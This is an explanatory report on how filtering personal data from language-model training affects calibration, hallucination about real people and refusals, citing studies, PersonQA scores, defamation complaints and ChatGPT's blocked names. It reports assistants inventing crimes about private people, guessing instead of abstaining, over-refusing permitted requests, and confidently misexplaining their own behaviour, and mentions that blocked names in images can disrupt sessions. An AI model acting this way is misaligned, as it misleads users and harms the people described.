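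The model was still less confident about people outside its training data than about people in it, so its confidence could help distinguish the two groups. Staufer and Morehouse measured how strongly eight finished models associated facts with names, and the combined scores also reliably separated famous people from invented ones. Even if a model is too confident about unfamiliar people, its lower confidence can therefore be a useful warning if software or further training makes use of the difference.

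A developer might instead try to add the missing people later, for example if a filter had masked local politicians by mistake. Zucchet and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the original people within a few hundred training steps and at first learned little about the new ones. The loss was greater when they added more people. Mixing the original biographies into the new data reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the early drop.

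Further training on people who were already in the data but rarely mentioned caused no such drop, and it raised accuracy on those people from about 50% to nearly 70%. If large models behave similarly, developers should correct a filter's mistakes before pretraining, because adding people afterwards could reduce the model's knowledge of others.

### Training a model without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) removed far more than a privacy filter would. They wanted models to rely on supplied documents instead of remembered facts, so they masked the names of people, places, organizations, products and events, among other things. They replaced each name with a numbered placeholder, such as PERSON467, which stayed the same throughout a document, but they kept dates and numbers. In a check of 50 documents, the masking software found about 87%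 of the names.

The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the masked version. The models had 135 million to 3 billion parameters, and the training sets had 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. Masking almost eliminated closed-book knowledge. On LAMA, a test of simple facts, it lowered the accuracy of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens from 33.8% to 3.7%.

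Some of that drop was inevitable because the researchers also masked names in the questions, and no model can work out where PERSON74 was born without a document. They also list a closed-book score of 2.9% for a masked model given real names, the same as with masked questions. But they discuss only the results with documents for that test, so it isn't clear whether they measured the closed-book score separately.

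Masking names removed most of the knowledge only when it was thorough and began at the start of pretraining. When the researchers masked half of the names that the software found, a model trained on 2.5 billion tokens answered 20.9% of closed-book questions correctly, compared with 34.1% without masking. With three-quarters masked, it answered 9.0%. Continuing an ordinary model's pretraining on masked text lowered its accuracy only to 28.5%.

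When Cohen and colleagues supplied documents, the masked models were better calibrated and less likely to answer without evidence. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Natural Questions is a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Test | Training tokens | With names | Names masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, documents supplied | 20 billion | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| AUROC, documents supplied | 20 billion | 0.768 | 0.806 |
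| Score on Natural Questions, with search results supplied | 20 billion | 37.2 | 47.1 |
| Abstention on the same questions | 20 billion | 12% | 21% |
| Unsupported answers on Natural Questions, when the model could choose to search | 10 billion | 21.5% | 13.2% |

Abstention here means withholding an answer for lack of evidence, unlike a refusal, which follows from a rule. In the last test, the masked model also searched more often than the ordinary model, on 56% of the questions compared with 41%. In one example from a fact-checking test, the models received the claim that Taylor Swift had written a song about artificial intelligence, with no evidence for or against it. The ordinary model answered that the claim was false. The masked model, which received a placeholder instead of Swift's name, answered that there was not enough information.

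The improvement seems to depend on how the text is altered. With 10 billion training tokens, the ordinary model had an ECE of 0.115. Masking names lowered it to 0.083, compared with 0.109 for masking random words at the same rate and 0.104 for replacing names with others of the same type. Replacing names resembles pseudonymization, but the researchers describe it as breaking identity, so pseudonymization with consistent names might do better.

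The study's confidence measure may exaggerate the benefit of masking. It is the probability of the first token in the answer. The masked models' tokenizer keeps each placeholder as one token, but "Leonardo DiCaprio" normally takes several, and the first may be only part of "Leonardo". The measure could therefore cover more of the answer in a masked model than in an ordinary one.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

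Zucchet and colleagues gave an unfamiliar name to a model that had learned facts about thousands of other people. The masked models had learned few facts about named people. In that respect they resemble Zucchet's model before it learned about individuals, when its confidence about unfamiliar people was about right. The masked models' test questions also contained placeholders instead of names.

Masked text also trains a model to be uncertain. After "PERSON74 was born in", many continuations are possible, and a model predicts best by spreading its probability over them. In the runs with 10 billion tokens, the masked models had a much higher prediction loss at the end of pretraining, 2.14 compared with 0.82. A masked question resembles the training text because it contains the same kind of placeholder. But a user who asks about Marta Lind types her real name, and the model may not treat it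 as it would a placeholder.

Cohen and colleagues measured ECE only with documents supplied. A model with a document has to find the answer in the text or recognize that it isn't there, and good calibration on that task doesn't guarantee good calibration on closed-book questions. They also fine-tuned each model on training examples from every benchmark, which gave it a chance to adjust its confidence to those types of questions. When they tested a masked model on real names, again with documents, its fact-checking score fell from 93.8 to 89.6 and its other scores changed little, but they report no calibration error for that test.

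A typical privacy filter would create conditions closer to those in Zucchet's experiment. It removes private individuals but keeps public figures, so the model still learns facts about many named people, and users then ask by name about people who were removed. It also leaves most places and organizations in the text, which the model can use to make plausible guesses. This is a reason to expect the model to be somewhat overconfident about excluded people.

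Ordinary web text could reduce that overconfidence, though. In Zucchet's experiment, each person in the training data had about 32 biographies on average, so the model had little training on people who appear only once. The web mentions many people only once or twice, and confident guesses about them are usually wrong, so training on these mentions should make a model more cautious. A filter that masks private individuals would remove many of these examples along with the personal data. This is a hypothesis, and one result counts against it. When Zucchet and colleagues gradually added new people during training, the model's overconfidence changed little.

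Scale could also affect the results. Neither study used a model with more than 3 billion parameters, and large commercial models train on trillions of tokens, not billions. Cohen and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would hold at that scale.

### The missing experiment

Neither study shows how a large assistant trained with an ordinary privacy filter would rate its confidence about a named private individual. Comparing existing models wouldn't show this either. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of how confidently models predict gendered pronouns, found that GPT-J was better calibrated than some more heavily filtered models and suggests that filtering affects confidence. But those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that filtering was the cause.

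A better test would train otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text. Wei and colleagues have already made much of the material for such a test. They invented biographies with nine facts each, including a name, a nationality and a birthday, then randomly chose how often each biography would appear and left some out. All the text they inserted, including the biographies, made up 0.08% of their smaller training set, and the models showed no loss of general ability.

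Researchers could insert these biographies into web text, then train one model on that text and another on a copy filtered with a tool such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter. A third model, trained on a copy with random words masked at the same rate, would show how much of any change came from masking in general. They should also insert invented public figures, such as government ministers with hundreds of mentions, to test whether the filter's mistakes affect a model's confidence about people it should have kept. All the models would then need the same post-training, because results for base models might not carry over to assistants.

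The test questions should use people's real names as they appear in the biographies, and the models should get no documents with them. In one round, the models would have to answer every question. In another, they could say "I don't know", and the researchers would count refusals separately. The researchers would measure confidence from token probabilities, repeated answers and stated percentages, before and after post-training.

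Researchers would also need to report results separately for people whose data the filter removed completely, people whose data it removed only partly, public figures, and people who were never in the filtered or unfiltered training set. Averaging over different kinds of facts could also mislead, because a model given only a name should be far more confident about the person's gender than about their birth date.

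The most useful comparison would be between the models' answers about the same person. Suppose filtering reduces accuracy on questions about Lind from 50% to 5%. If average confidence also falls from 50% to 5%, the filter has removed knowledge without harming calibration, but if confidence stays near 50%, the filter has made the model overconfident about her. Asking both models about people missing from both training sets would test the hypothesis about web text by showing whether filtering changes a model's confidence about strangers in general.

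This would take many more than 100 questions. A model with 5% accuracy would answer only about five of 100 correctly, too few for a reliable AUROC. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* had this problem to a lesser degree, with 99 short-answer questions per model.

Researchers could start with a test that takes less compute, because Wei and colleagues have published their models and a record of how often each biography appears in the training data. Asking the model with 8 billion parameters about people whose biographies never appeared would show whether it is overconfident about them. This would repeat Zucchet's test on a model about 180 times as large that had trained mostly on ordinary web text, though it wouldn't test a privacy filter.

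## Hallucination about individuals

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations about real people can include invented jobs, marriages or murders. Excluding personal data from training could make them more common, because it leaves fewer texts about each person, and models often make up details when the true ones appeared rarely or never in their training data. Post-training doesn't fully prevent this. A filter meant to protect Marta Lind could therefore lead an assistant to make up her employer instead of naming the right one, and the false statement would conflict with the GDPR's duty of accuracy.

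Nobody seems to have trained the same model with and without a privacy filter and counted each version's false statements about people. The evidence is indirect and comes from a theorem, small models trained on controlled data, tests of finished assistants, and complaints from people about whom assistants produced false statements.

### Why facts that appear once matter

The argument's best support is a theorem about singleton facts, which appear exactly once in the training data. In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a calibrated model must produce false statements at a rate close to the share of facts in its training data that are singletons. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that the theorem assumes that each document contains one statement, that the training data contains no falsehoods,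 that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that every statement missing from the data is equally likely to be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues in 2025, extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

The theorem builds on Alan Turing's estimate of how often something new will appear. If 12 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is about a 12% chance that the next bird will be of a new species. Similarly, the share of singletons in a training set estimates how often the next question will concern someone whose answer isn't in it. If the question is about a birth date, which follows no pattern, the model can only guess. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict ordinary text very badly, and pretraining rewards good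 prediction.

To prove this, the researchers use the language model as a classifier that sorts statements into true and false. For birthdays, the classifier accepts a date if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 364, because each person has 364 wrong dates. They test it on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. If the model has no information about Lind's birthday, the classifier can't separate the true date from the others and makes mistakes. The share of false statements the model generates is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, after small corrections. For facts without a pattern, this leads to a lower limit that holds with at least 99% probability:

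err ≥ sr − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

The term err is the share of the model's answers that are false, and sr is the singleton rate. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold, and pretraining tends to keep it small. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to sr, so the limit can't be much higher.

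The theorem covers base models and assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples, so it doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable for assistants. The paper points out that a program with a fixed list of answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make a false statement.

### An example with 100 people

Suppose a training set covers 100 people and each text gives one person's birth date. Twenty people appear in one text each and 80 appear in five each, for 420 texts in all. The table shows how several ways of removing texts would change the singleton rate.

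| Training data | Texts left | Singletons | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 420 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Half the texts removed at random | 210 | 22.5 expected | 10.7% |
| A filter catches each text with 80% probability | 84 expected | 36.8 expected | about 44% |
| The 20 rarest people removed entirely | 400 | 0 | 0% |

When half the texts are removed, each of the 20 rarest people has an even chance of keeping their only text, which leaves ten singletons on average. Each person with five texts has a 5/32 chance of keeping exactly one, which adds an average of 12.5 singletons.

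On average, ten of the removed texts are about people who had only one text, and another 12.5 are about people who had five texts and lost them all. If users asked about people in the same proportions as the removed texts, 22.5 of every 210 questions, or 10.7%, would be about someone missing from the remaining data.

According to a looser version of the result in the paper's introduction, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. In this example, 20 of the 100 birth dates appear once, but the rate is 4.8% because the formal definition divides by the number of texts.

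The formula also gives no useful lower limit for a dataset this small, because the term with √N is about 3.5, far more than any singleton rate. With a million times as many people in the same proportions, that term falls below one percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model would then give false answers to at least 3.5% of questions, or 9.1% after random removal.

Random removal therefore supports the argument, and an imperfect filter supports it even more, because it leaves some people who had several texts with only one. The filter in the table catches 80% of texts, which is within the range of recall that Uppala found for Privacy Filter on most outside datasets. A real training set would also contain a lot of text about public figures, so its overall rate would rise much less than the example's.

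Removing the 20 rarest people entirely lowers the limit to zero, but the model may still answer questions about them incorrectly. The theorem applies only to questions distributed like the training texts, and none of the remaining texts concern these people. A model could invent a birth date for each of the 20 without contradicting the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case closest to what a thorough privacy filter aims for.

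### Experiments that varied the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by changing how often facts appeared in training data. They first trained simple statistical models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records containing details such as an actor, a co-star, a title and a director. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records among those the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration also increased.

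The researchers then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models hallucinated less when fewer facts were singletons. Of the available evidence, this comes closest to testing the theorem on facts about people, but the researchers varied how often biographies appeared rather than filtering people out.

Repeating some biographies could also reduce hallucination. In one model, showing it 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, which have the same general design as most current assistants, late repetition increased hallucination, but early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

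Miao and Kearns conclude that developers shouldn't always remove duplicates. This advice conflicts with privacy when the data is personal, because repeating someone's biography also makes it easier to extract word for word. A developer could repeat only texts about public figures, but nobody has tested whether that would reduce false statements about private individuals.

Some facts about people follow patterns, which weakens the assumption that every missing statement is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on chemical formulas and DNA changes and found that higher singleton rates produced more correct new answers. Their theory predicts one correct new statement for every false one if each plausible new statement has an even chance of being true. A model can also infer a person's gender from a first name, as GPT-4o did for most of Staufer and Morehouse's volunteers.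 Excluding personal data should therefore produce more false birth dates than false genders.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers another explanation, based on limited memory. In its experiments, small models trained on random strings gave some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. Giving facts more weight in training made this more common. Exclusion could therefore also reduce false statements, although this is speculative. If large models work the same way, removing millions of private details might leave more capacity for the remaining facts and reduce errors about public figures.

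### Asking about names and things that don't exist

To a model, a person completely excluded from its training data is much like someone who doesn't exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 23 models on 62,411 invented concepts, such as "Battle for Wagner", made by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only names that never appeared in Dolma, a public training set, so almost any description of these concepts is a hallucination.

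Six open models invented an answer to 33.4% of questions about what a thing was, compared with 16.2% of questions about whether it existed. On a smaller set of invented terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did so for 42% of the first kind of question and 6% of the second. A question that assumes someone exists, such as "Where did Marta Lind study?", may also make a model more likely to invent an answer.

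Hallucination rates also varied widely between models. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 73.3% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3%. The most cautious models also tended to abstain more often when asked about common, real things, so some of their low hallucination rates came from answering fewer questions. The researchers checked 64 responses in which a model had abstained and found that 17% still contained false claims about related things.

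These rates don't apply directly to people, because Jung and Gonen removed people's names from one source and no other category covers people. But the models responded to invented concepts much as they did to rare real ones. Abstention rates for invented and rare concepts had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common ones. The researchers also found that web search often helped assistants abstain, probably because it returned no matches.

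Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models people's names, asked whether they recognized a specific real person by each one, and told them not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered yes for 5.1% of the invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna for 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 19.9%. The researchers had excluded names of notable people but not of everyone with a minor public record, so a few of these answers may have been correct.

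A false claim to recognize someone doesn't always lead to a false biography. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well models recognize people and found that some often answered "unknown" about people with little public record, while others never did and always wrote a confident biography. Excluding personal data from training can't alone explain this difference, since both groups of models lacked the same information.

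### Common facts that displace rare ones

A model can make false statements about someone even when its training data contains the right answer. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how frequent facts displace rarer ones that share most of their wording. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered "Kim Jong Un" because the country's name influenced the answer more than the word "singer" did.

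They trained models from scratch on artificial sequences in which one kind of statement was 2 to 100 times as common as a similar one. They measured how often the model gave the common answer to the rare question, relative to how often it answered the common question correctly. This relative rate, R, followed a simple formula:

R = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

P is how many times more often the common statement appears, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Larger models displaced rare facts more than smaller models did.

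Partial exclusion could therefore cause errors in another way. Suppose that 50 texts describe a government minister and five describe a private individual in similar words. If a filter removes four of the five, the ratio rises from 10 to 50 and the formula predicts more errors about the private individual. If it removes all five, the model has no facts about that person for the minister's to displace, but it may still answer questions about them with facts about the minister.

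That risk is greatest for people who share a name with someone famous. Wang and Song gave three models short texts about ordinary people with celebrities' names, such as "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", and asked for the person's occupation. The correct answer was that the text didn't reveal it. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17% of the time, but the other two models never did. Wang and Song eliminated the errors by adding one sentence, which said that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure.

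When the text gave an occupation that contradicted the celebrity's, none of the models substituted the celebrity's. A private person named Sheryl Crow is therefore more at risk of being confused with the singer when an assistant has no information about her. Excluding her pages from the training data while keeping the singer's would leave the assistant without that information.

Other errors have little to do with missing data. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on descriptions that fit two similar scientists except for one fact, which ruled out one of them. Across eight configurations of commercial models, 2.5% to 37.2% of answers named the wrong scientist. In many of these cases, the model had answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately.

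In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched training data for the source of false answers about where US senators had studied. For Meta's Llama models, they often found the correct information in C4, a large collection of web text. The exact training data for these models isn't public, so C4 was only a likely source. But a privacy filter should leave public figures such as senators alone, so exclusion from the training data is an unlikely cause of these errors.

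### Signals that a name is familiar

A model would make fewer false statements about excluded people if it could detect that a name is unfamiliar and abstain. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signs of such a mechanism in language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that researchers can examine and change. Some features were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it couldn't. The names included those of basketball players, films, cities and songs. Changing these features changed whether the chat version of the model declined to answer.

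*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model's internal activity favors declining to answer a question about a name. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this default and let the model answer. When the researchers activated these features for Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model falsely stated that he played chess.

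The same mechanism can fail without interference if a name is familiar but the answer isn't available. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one written by other people. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress its default of declining to answer, although the model couldn't recall which papers were his. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* notes that this could explain why models sometimes invent facts about well-known people but decline to answer about obscure ones.

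Later work casts doubt on how much models rely on the features that Ferrando and colleagues found. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested two of them in Gemma 2 2B and confirmed that they distinguish known from unknown names. Strongly activating the unknown-name feature raised abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%. But setting it to a high but naturally occurring value raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The original experiments had pushed the feature far beyond its normal range.

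They also swapped the features' values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Giving a known-name question the unknown-name feature's value from an unknown-name question produced only 12% of the normal difference in abstention, and doing the same with the known-name feature produced 5%. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping a broader signal produced 89% of the difference, but removing that signal reduced the difference by only 7%. Models evidently contain information about whether a name is familiar, but no single feature seems to control how they use it.

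If familiarity does affect abstention, it matters how a filter removes someone's data. Removing every mention of Lind should leave her name unfamiliar, making it easier for the model to abstain. Removing her biography but leaving her name in newsletters and choir programs could make the name familiar without giving the model any facts to answer with. The same could happen if a filter keeps a public figure's name but masks their birth date. No experiment has tested this with a privacy filter.

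### Why post-training doesn't stop guessing

Developers could train an assistant to answer "I don't know" whenever it lacks information about someone, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual tests discourage them from doing so. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth could give partial credit, although its grading guidelines might still rate such an admission below an answer that contains hallucinations.

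Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing Lind's university correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, guessing averages 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 points, so abstaining is better. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model would then gain by answering only when its chance of being right exceeded t.

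Changing the prompt alone doesn't always prevent hallucination. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different wrong dates. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for his dissertation.

But models differ in how they respond to unfamiliar names, so missing data doesn't inevitably lead to false statements. Post-training probably accounts for much of the difference, and the argument against excluding personal data is weaker for models that often abstain.

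OpenAI has measured this with PersonQA, a test on publicly available facts about people. The table gives scores from OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), and from its model card for the open gpt-oss models (August 2025). The last column assumes that the first two are shares of all questions and that the model did not answer the rest.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Share of answers that were false |
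|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 20% |
| o1 (April card) | 47% | 16% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 49% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16% | 53% | 77% |

The newer o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but also twice as many false ones. OpenAI said this was because o3 tends to make more claims overall. The scores also vary between reports. OpenAI listed o4-mini's hallucination rate as 48% in April and 36% in August.

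These results don't show the effect of privacy filtering, because the models differ in size, training data and post-training, and OpenAI hasn't published how much personal data it removed for each one. PersonQA also tests public facts, which a filter aimed at private individuals should mostly keep. All these models are more than a year old, so the scores don't show how often OpenAI's current models make false statements about people.

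### Complaints and lawsuits

People have complained to regulators or gone to court over false statements that assistants produced about them. The companies haven't disclosed whether a filter removed text about these people, so outsiders can only judge whether missing data is a plausible cause.

It is plausible in the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public profile. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. The group noted that the answer mixed the invented crime with correct details, including his hometown and the number and sex of his children.

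If little or no text about Holmen was in the training data, the model may have built the story from patterns in Norwegian crime reports. The 21-year prison sentence in the story fits that explanation, since 21 years is the usual maximum in Norway. The correct details could have been lucky guesses or traces of real information. Because Holmen had no public profile, there would have been few pages about him to remove. The case therefore shows what can happen when data is missing, but it doesn't show that a privacy filter was the cause. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story.

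Missing data is a much less likely cause in the case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. In 2023, Reuters reported that Hood was considering a defamation suit because ChatGPT had produced false claims that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had in fact reported the bribery, which involved a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. News stories had covered his role, so the model was probably trained on text linking his name to the scandal but confused the whistleblower with the offenders. Removing some of those stories could have made this error more likely, while removing all of them might have kept the model from linking him to the scandal. OpenAI later blocked ChatGPT from producing his name.

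In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot also falsely described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had spent years reporting on trials, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. Copilot searches the web, where his name appears on many articles about these crimes. It likely confused the author of the articles with their subject, so adding more of his court reports to the training data probably wouldn't have helped.

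The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The lawsuit was real, but it didn't mention Walters. The journalist had given ChatGPT a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT invented a summary although it couldn't open the link. It lacked the text of the complaint, rather than training data about Walters. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes.

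A complaint that noyb filed in Austria in April 2024 is less dramatic but fits the argument against exclusion most closely. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong birth date for a public figure instead of answering that it didn't know. A birth date is the kind of fact without a pattern that the theorem covers, and the model would have had to guess if the date was missing from its training data.

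## Answering users who ask about people

When an assistant doesn't answer a question about Marta Lind, there are four possible reasons. It may never have learned the answer, perhaps because a filter removed every page about her. It may have learned too little to be sure. Its developer may have trained it to refuse questions of that kind. Or separate software may have blocked the answer before it reached the user.

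Excluding personal data from training causes ignorance and can add to uncertainty. Refusals and blocks suppress answers, but the model may still hold the information. Users often can't tell whether the reason is ignorance, uncertainty, a refusal or a block, because "I can't help with that" fits all four. The evidence comes from developers' published rules, news reports about ChatGPT and experiments on invented people. None of it compares assistants trained with and without a privacy filter.

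### What developers want assistants to refuse

OpenAI publishes the most detailed rules in its *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how its models should behave. The assistant must refuse requests for private or sensitive details about another person, even if those details are already online. What counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, the assistant should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. The rule has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can switch it off.

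In its examples, OpenAI also counts too much caution as a mistake. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number, the assistant should give the office number, and refusing on privacy grounds is a violation. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal cell phone number, the assistant should decline and offer official channels. Refusing to list real estate agents in Plano, Texas, is also a violation. If a user wants the home addresses and credit card details of everyone at a company, the assistant should withhold them but suggest another way to start a business partnership. Both a flat refusal and a plan to collect the data are violations in that case.

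By these standards, an assistant should give out the number of Lind's pharmacy but not her home number. If a privacy filter masked both numbers in the training data, the assistant can't supply the pharmacy's number from memory, even though these standards allow it to.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganizes the document around five values, including harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, though the new one puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information when it explains the purpose of the highest-level rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a new section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and material from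 tools. He also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the rules are better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of what ChatGPT does.

OpenAI also lets people ask it to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs, according to its August 2025 privacy chart. This is suppression, which can leave the model itself unchanged.

Anthropic relies less on specific rules than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The January 2026 version lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values that Claude should weigh against one another. Weighing values lets Claude handle cases that no rule covers, but it will make it harder for outsiders to show that a particular refusal was a mistake. Google's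 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy mainly restricts users, who may not track people without their consent or use personal data without legally required consent.

### Why exclusion can distort measurements of refusal

Testing such rules takes at least two error rates:

wrongful refusal rate = permitted requests refused ÷ all permitted requests

wrongful disclosure rate = private requests answered correctly ÷ all private requests

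An assistant that refuses every question about people has a disclosure rate of 0%, but it is useless for answering those questions. Disclosure and refusal rates therefore mean little unless they are read together. OpenAI reports neither in its Model Spec or its privacy chart.

Excluding personal data makes the disclosure rate harder to interpret. Suppose researchers ask two models for 1,000 private phone numbers. One was trained on unfiltered text, learned 50 of the numbers and refuses 80% of the requests, so it discloses about ten. The other was trained on filtered text and learned only five, but it never refuses, so it discloses all five. Its disclosure rate is half that of the first model only because it learned fewer numbers. If its developer later adds web search, it may disclose every number it can find.

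A fair test of refusal would therefore give both models the private information, in a document or through search, and check whether they pass it on. It would also count invented phone numbers separately, because they reveal nothing about Lind but may belong to strangers, who could then get calls meant for Lind.

### The names ChatGPT couldn't write

Blocks on output work differently from trained refusals. In November 2024, when users asked ChatGPT who David Mayer was, it began to answer, then deleted its text and displayed an error message, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused problems.

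Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal; Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, both law professors; David Faber, a television news anchor; and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority. The names stopped ChatGPT in any context but had no effect when software developers used the same models through their own interface, so the cause was a filter on ChatGPT's output rather than anything the models had learned.

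The practice probably began with Hood. He gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the false claims, and in April 2023 the company agreed to filter them out. By the middle of that year, Ars Technica had noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write his name. Turley had also complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist.

Complaints about false statements don't explain every case. Mark Walters sued OpenAI, but his name caused no error. Zittrain said he had never asked for his name to be excluded. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* connects the block on Scorza's name with a request he made under the GDPR to have his data deleted. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that the investor Justine Moore found at least six more blocked names, some belonging to people who had made similar requests. If those requests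 led to the blocks, OpenAI responded to demands for erasure by hiding output, but the company hasn't confirmed this. OpenAI first said ChatGPT may withhold information to protect people's privacy, and later said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It then lifted that block.

### What a block costs people who share a name

A filter that looks for a name affects everyone who has it. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) describes David Mayer, a theater professor in Manchester who for years had trouble with travel, payments and academic correspondence because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. Mayer died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the watch list had anything to do with ChatGPT's failure to say the name.

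Living people named David Mayer faced more practical problems. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student with that name. ChatGPT would stop at the name, even though sorting the list reveals nothing about anyone. Futurism reports that when one user set their own name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, it refused to acknowledge the name.

Blocking names also makes an assistant easier to disrupt. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that a barely legible blocked name in an image could end a ChatGPT session without the user understanding why. Ars Technica pointed out that website owners could use the same weakness to keep ChatGPT from processing their pages.

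A block may also harm the person it is meant to protect. ChatGPT could no longer credit Hood for exposing a bribery scandal. Turley told The New York Times that people in his position were first falsely accused and then "effectively erased by the program after the error was raised".

A narrower filter would stop a specific false claim about a specific person, which is what OpenAI had agreed to do for Hood. This is much harder than blocking a name, because a model can word the same accusation in many ways and the filter has to identify which David Mayer an answer is about. Matching a name takes almost no computation and never misses the exact spelling, which may be why OpenAI chose it. But blocking a common name to protect one person can affect thousands of others who share it, though the harm to others is small when the name is rare.

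### Telling the four reasons apart

An assistant's explanation of why it didn't answer can offer clues about its training but can't establish the cause. After OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer's name, a New York Times reporter asked ChatGPT what had happened. It answered that it wasn't sure and could normally mention any name. The filter was separate software, and nothing in the model's training would have informed it of the block. By contrast, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that models often explain their own behavior confidently, as if they knew the cause.

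Changing the question gives better evidence. The table shows what to expect from three checks, with web search and saved memories turned off.

| Reason for not answering | A harmless task that includes the name | The same question about an invented person | The same question with the answer supplied in a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the fact | Completes the task | Responds in the same way | Answers |
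| Unsure | Completes the task | Abstains more often | Answers |
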